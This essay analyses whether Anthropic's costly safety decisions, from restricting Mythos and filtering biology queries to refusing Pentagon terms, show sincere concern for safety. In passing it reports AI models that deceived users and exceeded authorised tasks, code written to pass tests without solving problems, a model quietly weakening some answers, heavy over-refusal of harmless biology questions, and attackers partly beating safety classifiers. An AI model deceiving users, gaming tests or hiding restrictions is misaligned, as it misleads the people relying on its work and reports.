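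In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 70 more organisations, for a total of around 120. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. A company spokesperson answered that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the dispute was over 70 organisations, so the denial doesn't show that Anthropic had enough chips to serve millions of customers.

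There is good reason to doubt that a chip shortage fully explains why Anthropic limited access. A company that was only short of chips would want to sell its supply to whoever paid most. Anthropic instead chose users by their role in defending software and gave much of the supply away, including to open-source groups with little money. It also tried to add users while it was supposedly running out of capacity, and later extended access to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

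The filters on Fable are even stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos and the generally available Fable 5.2 share an underlying model. Anthropic can therefore serve one about as cheaply as the other, yet it sells Mythos only to vetted organisations. A shortage of chips can't explain this restriction. The company was evidently worried about misuse, or at least about being blamed for it.

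This shows that the concern was genuine, but not that it caused the delay. Either reason may have been enough on its own. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos widely before June, its caution cost very little in those months.

The most likely explanation is that a chip shortage would have limited any release in April, and that Anthropic chose who got the model, and kept the unfiltered version restricted afterwards, because it was concerned about misuse.

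Anthropic also gained from the restriction. The announcement made Mythos famous, and the limited release lowered the chance that criminals would use the model in an attack for which Anthropic might have to pay. Axios reported that the government, which was fighting Anthropic in court over military uses, began to mend relations with the company once government agencies wanted Mythos. A general release would also have given agencies the model, so only part of this last benefit came from the restriction.

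Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90 of 100 sincere labs would have restricted Mythos in April, and that 50 of 100 profit-seeking labs would have done the same because of the chips, the publicity and the legal risk. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was sincere should then be 64 per cent confident. That makes the restriction moderate evidence of sincerity, slightly weaker than the quiet delay of 2022, even though it probably cost more money.

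### Three weeks off the market in June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop offering it and Mythos 5 to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. The company responded by switching off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

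The government feared that hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported that a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concerns about Chinese access had contributed to the decision (*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). Anthropic replied that the method it had seen revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

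In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable had been off the market for 19 days. Under the same assumptions as before, that cost Anthropic between $80 million and $310 million, a range that overlaps with the estimates for the voluntary delay.

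Anthropic had to obey, so what it lost during these 19 days is not evidence of sincerity and does not belong in a total of its losses over Mythos.

Events before the order are slightly more informative. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He could have made that sacrifice but chose not to. But if he believed the weakness was trivial, he would have expected almost no safety gain from withdrawing the model, and a company sincere about safety would also have refused.

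Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, points out that Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI days before it blocked Anthropic's AI. Anthropic said it still supported such a power, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Its objection to the block is consistent with that position, but a company that wanted to sell a new product would also object.

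### GPT-6.1 Astra and whether it could have been sold

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

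Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a better model, but they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. For every $10 billion of annualised revenue, a month's delay costs about $40 million if the new model would have raised sales by 5%, or about $170 million if by 20%. OpenAI also lost some of what it had spent on GPT-6.1, though it may have reused part of the work in that model's successor.

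A cynic would say OpenAI had no sellable product. Businesses use these models as agents, which can send messages, change files and spend money without asking about each step. A company won't pay for long for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and it may sue if the agent causes damage. On this view, OpenAI acted like any manufacturer whose product fails inspection.

But customers do buy models with faults of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes wrote code to pass a test without solving the underlying problem. Programmers complained but still used the model heavily, because it was good at most other things. Whether GPT-6.1 could have been sold therefore depends on how often it misbehaved and whether customers would have noticed.

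The two reported faults give a lab different commercial reasons to delay a release. An agent that exceeds its authority tends to annoy users quickly, so a profit-seeking lab has good reason to fix it first. A deceptive model may please users, at least for a while, because it can report success on work it hasn't finished. A lab that holds back a model mainly because it deceives users is giving up sales it could probably have made, which is better evidence that the lab's concern for safety is sincere.

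OpenAI had also limited its own options to some extent. For GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview. When the company paused some work on Astra in August, Altman wrote that it had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If OpenAI had released a model a few weeks later that had failed its alignment tests, that statement would have looked empty, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

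Those pressures would have influenced a profit-seeking company too, so shelving GPT-6.1 is probably weaker evidence than restricting Mythos. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published the test results and they showed faults that most buyers would have tolerated or missed.

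## Safeguards that make the product worse

A lab that shelves a model loses a few weeks of sales, but building safeguards into a model makes it a little slower, more expensive or less helpful for as long as it is on sale. Anthropic's most visible safeguards of this kind are in biology, where its filters block requests from scientists as well as from the few people who might want a weapon.

### Opus 4 and a threshold it might have crossed

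In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for ASL-3 protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. The company was still evaluating it on launch day. It said it wanted the protections running before they were needed, and it expected the first version to have faults it could fix only once the protections were in use. It also kept the right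 to remove them if the tests showed they weren't needed.

Anthropic's own rules limited its choice. As the company explained at the time, they required the stricter protections for any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. It could have finished the tests first and released Opus 4 late, or declared the model safe on incomplete evidence. Launching under ASL-3 let it follow its rules and release the model on time, so we should compare the cost of that decision with the cost of a delay, as well as with the cost of launching without safeguards.

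One half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and at most 5 gigabytes could leave each hour, a thief would need more than eight days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

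Securing the model weights hardly affects Anthropic's customers, but it takes engineers' time and inconveniences researchers. The weights are also the most valuable thing Anthropic owns, and a competitor who stole them could sell the same model for less. A profit-seeking lab would adopt most of these security measures to protect its own business, so they are little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

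The other half is meant to stop customers from getting help with weapons. It relies mainly on classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and forbidden, has a language model produce thousands of examples of each, and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. It also monitors conversations afterwards and pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers.

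At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company was leaving out some weapons that could kill people but probably not start a pandemic. The magazine reported that Anthropic was trying not to make Claude less useful than its rivals. Anthropic had therefore designed the 2025 safeguards to lose as few sales as possible.

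### What the filters cost to run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gave the first figures. The classifiers increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. The paper has more than 40 authors, most of them at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how much engineering time the work took.

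Those costs soon fell. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system in which a first check, which needs very little computing, reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first check reuses calculations that the main model has already made. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. It needed one fortieth of the computing of a single-classifier design, which had needed about 50 per cent more than the older system. Together these figures give an overhead of roughly 1 per cent, though this is only an estimate because the systems were tested on different models. At that rate, for every $1 billion a lab spends on answering requests, the classifiers would now cost about $9 million instead of $237 million.

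The filters make misuse much harder but not impossible. Both papers report that paid attackers spent well over a thousand hours on them without finding a general method that got full answers to every test question. The attackers did extract some harmful information, though, and experts have beaten intermediate versions of the filters.

At 1 per cent, the computing bill is too small to be evidence about motives. But people who ask about pathogens can be refused far more often than the overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent suggests, because that rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens.

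### Why a strict filter stops so many harmless questions

Suppose people send a lab 10 million requests, of which 100 come from someone who wants a weapon and 100,000 are ordinary questions about biology. On a lenient setting, a safety filter blocks 80 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of everything else, or about 5,000 requests. Even on this setting, more than 98 per cent of the blocked requests are harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare.

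On a strict setting, the filter stops 95 of the dangerous requests but also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or 100,000. Compared with a looser setting, it catches 15 more dangerous requests and turns away 95,000 more harmless ones, which is more than 6,000 for each extra dangerous request it catches.

Nearly all of the false alarms affect biologists, and a programmer using the same model would notice no difference. If every false alarm falls on a biology question, the lenient filter blocks one biology question in 20 and the strict filter blocks practically all of them.

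The strict setting may still be right. If each false alarm costs the lab 50 cents in lost business, the extra ones cost $47,500, and even a small chance of preventing an epidemic is worth far more than that. But the lab pays the $47,500 itself, while the rest of the world would bear most of the harm from an epidemic. How strictly a lab sets its filter is therefore better evidence about its motives than whether it has one.

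### Fable 5 and the biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company said it did this deliberately, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users. Opus, a weaker model, answered those queries instead. Anthropic's own assessments had found that Fable could give a malicious user significant help that was not available anywhere else.

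The complaints began at once. Silicon Canals reported that when The Verge and Business Insider tried Fable, it passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the filter was being triggered by practically the first message of new programming sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators also had trouble measuring Fable's abilities, because they had to search the logs to find out which of the two models had done each task.

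The timing was awkward because Anthropic was promoting Fable for drug discovery, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* noted. Some critics objected to the whole approach. The blogger Cremieux argued in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that people working in biosecurity don't understand how biomedical science advances and shouldn't shape rules for it.

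Amodei put the biological safeguards on his October list of costly decisions. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, he said that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors use them as a selling point. Plenty of outside evidence shows that biologists are annoyed, but the evidence that Anthropic lost customers as a result is weaker. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes AI requests, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. But programmers had also been complaining about the cybersecurity filters, and a routing company presumably benefits when customers spread their work over several models.

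*BioFirewall* (2026), an outside study on screening genetic designs for hazards, gave three Claude models a mix of toxin sequences and harmless ones and recorded how often each model refused to engage.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8 per cent | 37.6 per cent |

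Scientists who work with genetic sequences could reasonably call a model unusable if it refused more than a third of their harmless ones. But Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, and the difference between them on toxins is small enough to be chance, so most of Sonnet's false refusals brought no clear gain in safety. Badly tuned safeguards lose business too, but the loss is a sacrifice only if managers foresaw and accepted it.

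Anthropic did foresee the loss with Fable. It could have held the model back until the filter improved, which it said would have taken weeks or months. Launching with the crude filter was more profitable than waiting, because programmers and office workers could start paying for Fable straight away, but it was a sacrifice compared with launching on a lenient setting.

Any estimate of the sacrifice involves guesswork. If Anthropic's revenue ran at $60 billion a year that summer, and biology research would have provided 1 to 3 per cent of it, that research would have brought in $140 million to $415 million over the twelve weeks from the launch to the start of September. Most of the scientists probably stayed with Anthropic and used Opus, which they also pay for. If a quarter of the business went elsewhere, Anthropic lost roughly $35 million to $100 million, much less than the upper estimates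 for the Mythos delay.

The company also let users see the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable openly redirected questions about biology but weakened its answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user, so Anthropic evidently had the means to hide a restriction. Hiding the one on biology would have led to fewer jokes and fewer lost customers, at least until somebody noticed, so the open restriction was probably the more expensive choice.

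### Letting vetted scientists through

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut the number of redirected biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Patients asking about lab results and students revising for exams benefited most. Fable still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic conceded that professionals could not yet use Fable for research or drug development.

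Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets scientists at vetted organisations use Mythos with looser biology filters and all the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the beginning of September, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. At that time, access to Mythos was limited to American organisations. By November, Anthropic was offering the latest version to vetted life sciences organisations.

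In 2025 the ASL-3 rules already let Anthropic exempt trusted customers from some of the classifiers, and in July 2026 Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease grants that they might qualify for exemptions. It also offered 10,000 scientists free or cheap subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). The offer may have soothed some of them, but it's also an ordinary way to win customers.

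Verification can make a restriction much less costly. If a restriction costs a lab $100 million a year, and a vetting scheme that costs $5 million wins back $70 million of the lost business, the restriction now costs $35 million. Any sensible company would set up such a scheme, whatever its motives, so having one is no evidence of sincerity. The lower cost also makes Anthropic's restrictions weaker evidence of sincerity from the autumn of 2026 onwards than they were in June and July, when scientists had no way round them.

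An institution with a legal department can prove that it is legitimate and secure, but small laboratories may find this harder, and a two-person start-up may give up and use another company's model.

### Reasons to discount the signal

About a week before the 2025 launch, Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet. The revised RSP no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights, though they are among the people a thief would most want to bribe. At the launch, Anthropic said only that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

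The change may have been justified, because defending against trusted staff is very hard and an impossible standard helps nobody. But a company that rewrites a requirement just before it falls due avoids some of the cost of keeping its promise. If the missing defences would have taken two months to build, the revision saved Anthropic two months of Opus 4 sales. Outsiders couldn't force Anthropic to keep the original requirement, because such policies are voluntary in the United States, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the day of the launch, pointed out. The security half of ASL-3 was already a weak signal of Anthropic's motives, and the revision weakens it further, but it doesn't affect the classifiers.

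Anthropic's competitors soon adopted similar safeguards. OpenAI put them on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and Google took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. OpenAI has a vetting scheme too, and admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". If three labs with different attitudes to risk all installed filters within a few months, a profit-seeking lab probably had enough reason to do so. Anthropic was first by only two or three months, and its published research made it easier for the others to follow.

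This objection is much weaker against the 2026 restrictions. Amodei's remark that competitors sell against them makes sense only if the competitors' filters are looser. Filters were normal by then, but it was unusual for one to block a question about mitochondria.

Fear of liability could explain some of the caution. A lab whose chatbot had helped a poisoner would face lawsuits, an angry government and perhaps the loss of its licence to operate in some countries. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so lawsuits should make it worry more about small, likelier attacks than about a pandemic. In 2025 Anthropic was concentrating on pandemics, according to Kaplan. That fits concern about catastrophe better than concern about lawsuits, though it also fits a wish to keep the product useful.

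The most cynical explanation is that Anthropic keeps the best biology tools for itself. The company does have ambitions in biology. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* describes a May 2026 conference session in which Anthropic staff discussed hiring biologists and building laboratories. In September, the company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that it had a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

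Anthropic was also using its restricted models for this work. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results obtained partly with Mythos, and acknowledges in the same passage that the company's most capable model was closed to life sciences research. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced that nearly half of the proteins designed by Mythos 5.1 had bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Drug companies that were limited to Opus that summer had some reason to feel unfairly treated.

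Amodei's general reply about ulterior motives also applies to this suspicion, but he gave a specific reason for the biological safeguards. He said Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials measuring how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and had detected and blocked possible attempts to use the models for biological weapons.

That is a reason to restrict the public, but the company may also have welcomed the advantage. The advantage looks small, though, because outside scientists began to get access within three months of Fable's launch, and a new drug usually takes around ten years to reach patients. Redirecting schoolchildren's questions about cells also gave Anthropic no advantage in drug development, and it drew ridicule. The suspicion would be harder to dismiss if Anthropic started refusing access to drug companies that compete with its own laboratory, or made them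 wait for months while it let in universities.

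## Refused customers and refused uses

Anthropic's biology filters block individual questions from people who remain customers, but the company has also given up whole groups of customers. In September 2025 it stopped selling to firms controlled from China. In February 2026 it rejected a contract term that the US military demanded and lost the military's business.

### Companies controlled from China

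Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its products inside China, but a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary registered in another country, such as Singapore. Anthropic ended that access on 5 September 2025. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the new terms exclude any business, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. The same test applies to owners from Russia, Iran and North Korea. On its face, the rule covers a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner as well as an AI lab in Beijing.

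TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the ban's possible effect on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would be 4 per cent of revenue and $400 million would be 8 per cent. Even 4 per cent is probably a larger share of revenue than the six-week training delay of 2026 cost.

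Anthropic lost less profit than revenue, because it pays for computing each time Claude answers a request. If serving these customers cost 50 cents per dollar of sales, giving up $300 million in revenue would reduce profit by $150 million. If Anthropic was short of chips, it could sell the freed capacity to other customers and lose very little.

The Decoder noted that no major American AI company had made such a change before. OpenAI restricted access by users' location, regardless of who owned their employer. This is some evidence that the rule wasn't profitable, since a profit-seeking rival could have adopted it first.

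But Anthropic had a stronger business reason than most companies to ban Chinese-controlled firms. It argued that these firms could speed up their own AI development by *distillation*, training cheaper models on Claude's answers, and that their governments could force them to share data and help intelligence agencies. The Decoder thought the ban might affect firms such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all build competing models.

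A ban that cost $300 million a year would pay for itself if it kept imitators from taking 6 per cent of $5 billion in sales. Anthropic's revenue had grown fivefold since January, so its managers could expect much higher sales soon. If sales reached $20 billion, the ban would cover its cost by protecting 1.5 per cent of them.

The ban could not stop copying by itself, because a lab willing to open fake accounts can get access without a legitimate subsidiary in Singapore. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The ban also covered many companies that don't develop AI. A company worried only about copying could have banned AI developers and kept carmakers and banks as customers.

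The company may have expected political benefits too. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was questioning Anthropic's loyalty, Amodei cited the lost Chinese revenue as evidence of it. The law might also have eventually forced the change anyway. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that future American rules could stop it serving customers linked to China. If managers in 2025 thought such a rule was likely within a year or two, they were giving up less revenue than the headline figure.

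The ban probably had a net cost at first, but it is weak evidence of concern about AI safety. A company could adopt it out of patriotism, hostility to the Chinese government, or a desire to slow down competitors, without worrying about dangerous AI.

### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, involved more money and far more risk. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts.

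American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop it.

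In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged drafts by email from December. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

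The word "lawful" mattered because American agencies can legally buy some personal data, such as location records, from commercial brokers. A team of analysts can use this data to study a few hundred people, but an AI model could compile files on millions. A contract that allowed every lawful use might allow agencies to use a model this way.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

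Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal notice on 4 March was narrower and concerned military procurement.

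### The cost on the day of the refusal

The contract alone was small. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is 0.7 per cent of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Particle News reported for February.

Hegseth had threatened far more than that. Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in declarations supporting the company's lawsuit of 9 March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates.

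| Executive | What Anthropic stood to lose | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Annual revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy | All annual public-sector revenue expected in 2026 | More than $500 million |
| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | Expected sales through a partner that switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million |
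| Paul Smith | Deals under negotiation with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | Revenue in 2026 across the whole business | "Multiple billions" |

These estimates overlap, so we can't add them. They are also probably too high, because Anthropic had to show serious harm to get emergency relief. The company was much calmer in public. Semafor reported that Anthropic expected little effect on its business, and Anthropic told customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

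The two accounts can be consistent. Anthropic thought the law gave the designation a narrow scope, and Rao's estimate allowed for the chance that nervous customers would read it more broadly. Some did, with more than 100 business customers asking Anthropic about the risk of being associated with the company and one financial technology firm halving a $10 million contract. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, and Lockheed Martin expected only "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single model, according to Fortune (2026).

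An estimate of the expected loss on the day of the refusal has to allow for uncertainty about whether Hegseth would carry out his threat. Suppose managers were sure of losing $150 million a year in Pentagon business, and saw a 50 per cent chance of losing the other $350 million in public-sector revenue and a 20 per cent chance of losing another $2.5 billion from frightened private customers. The expected loss would have been $150 million plus $175 million plus $500 million, or $825 million, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

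The probabilities are guesses, and a manager who expected the courts to step in quickly would have chosen lower ones. Even so, the expected loss was probably several times the value of the contract.

Accepting the term would also have had costs. Thousands of Google employees had protested military AI work in 2018, and Anthropic had recruited people partly for its principles. If accepting would have driven out researchers worth $100 million to the company, the net cost of refusing was $100 million lower.

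### Two courts and two answers

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means (Lin, 2026). In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

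On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here" on a contract. The email makes it hard to believe that he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

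The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

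On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

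Whether the punishment was legal has little bearing on Anthropic's motives, but Lin's explanation of it affects the estimate of how much Anthropic lost by refusing. Publicity usually reduces the net loss from a sacrifice. If Lin is right, it increased Anthropic's loss, since a quiet refusal might have lost the company only the contract. Amodei published his refusal two days after hearing the threat, so he knew the officials already resented the press coverage.

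### Downloads, revenue and allies

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT, according to an article reposted by LightSource. Anthropic's annualised revenue was almost $20 billion by early March (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026)) and $47 billion by about the start of June. Over the same months the company's valuation rose from $380 billion to about $965 billion.

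The dispute can explain only a small part of the growth, although critics can point to these figures and call the refusal brilliant marketing. Revenue had already risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion before the refusal, and much of it came from programmers and large companies using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Free downloads bring in nothing until users pay. Anthropic would have needed about 3.4 million extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year to cover an expected loss of $825 million.

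Managers could have foreseen some of the goodwill. Amodei had published an essay in January that covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed both with the New York Times in February, so he had some idea of how people would react. He could not have known that the president would call his staff "Leftwing nut jobs", or that OpenAI would sign a contract with the Pentagon within hours. Those two events turned a contract dispute into a story millions followed.

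Groups with little else in common also supported Anthropic. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges joined briefs on its side in the Washington case. Employees of OpenAI and Google did too, in a personal capacity, which suggests that the refusal improved Anthropic's standing with the people it most wants to hire. The docket lists one outside brief supporting the department.

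The refusal also caused losses, though the California injunction limited them. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). In October Anthropic was still listing the dispute among the risks in its share prospectus, as Nolan reported. The refusal may have turned out profitable overall, but on 26 February the managers had no good reason to count on that.

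### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February. OpenAI accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected, which let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and weapons and had protected against both.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
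| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | At first, limits drawn from existing law. Days later, a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own safety software, use only through the cloud, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

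OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the government's rules, so if the department stopped requiring human control of some weapon, the limit would no longer apply to it. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until both sides agreed to change it. However, OpenAI had better practical means of noticing misuse. Anthropic's military version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

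In a message to his staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" and wrote that the department had turned down some of the same terms when Anthropic asked for them. He apologised for the message. OpenAI added the explicit ban on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own employees, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

Anthropic could probably have kept its contract by accepting wording like OpenAI's, and Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. It is therefore hard to argue that any sensible company would have refused. The comparison is weaker evidence about OpenAI's sincerity, because OpenAI may have believed that its software and staff would protect people better than a clause it couldn't enforce. Altman also said he wanted to calm the dispute, though OpenAI gained a customer by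 doing so.

### Principles that are not about losing control of AI

The department accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, but the emails count against that. In them, Amodei defended the same two limits that he later defended in public, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both limits had been in force for about two years, during which they drew little outside attention and Anthropic gained a top-secret security clearance.

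The refusal also angered many of the officials who should have liked the ban on Chinese-controlled companies. If Anthropic had adopted the ban to please Washington's national security establishment, it gave up much of the benefit five months later. Together, the two decisions are therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for its principles than two decisions that pleased the same audience would be.

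Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 60 of 100 companies willing to lose money for their stated principles would have refused the Pentagon, compared with 15 of 100 profit-seeking companies. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who began 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was the first kind of company should now be 80 per cent confident. On these numbers, the refusal is stronger evidence than the decisions to withhold models.

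But the principles were mainly political and ethical. Amodei's January essay called for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies", and a civil liberties group with no interest in advanced AI could share his objection to mass surveillance. That danger exists even if a government has full control of its AI. His objection to autonomous weapons is closer to the usual concerns about AI safety, because it rests on the risk that the model will make a fatal mistake. That objection applies to current models, so a more reliable Claude might remove it.

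Anthropic was not refusing to take part in war. The military used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had helped process intelligence and targeting data in the Iran war. When officials complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned one operation, Amodei assured them that the company had no objection to it.

A company that worried only about losing control of AI might have accepted the Pentagon's terms, to keep its own cautious engineers close to the most dangerous uses. Suppose 50 of 100 companies with that worry would have refused, and 35 of 100 companies without it would also have refused, some because they care about civil liberties. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that Anthropic fears losing control of AI would then be only 59 per cent confident after learning of the refusal.

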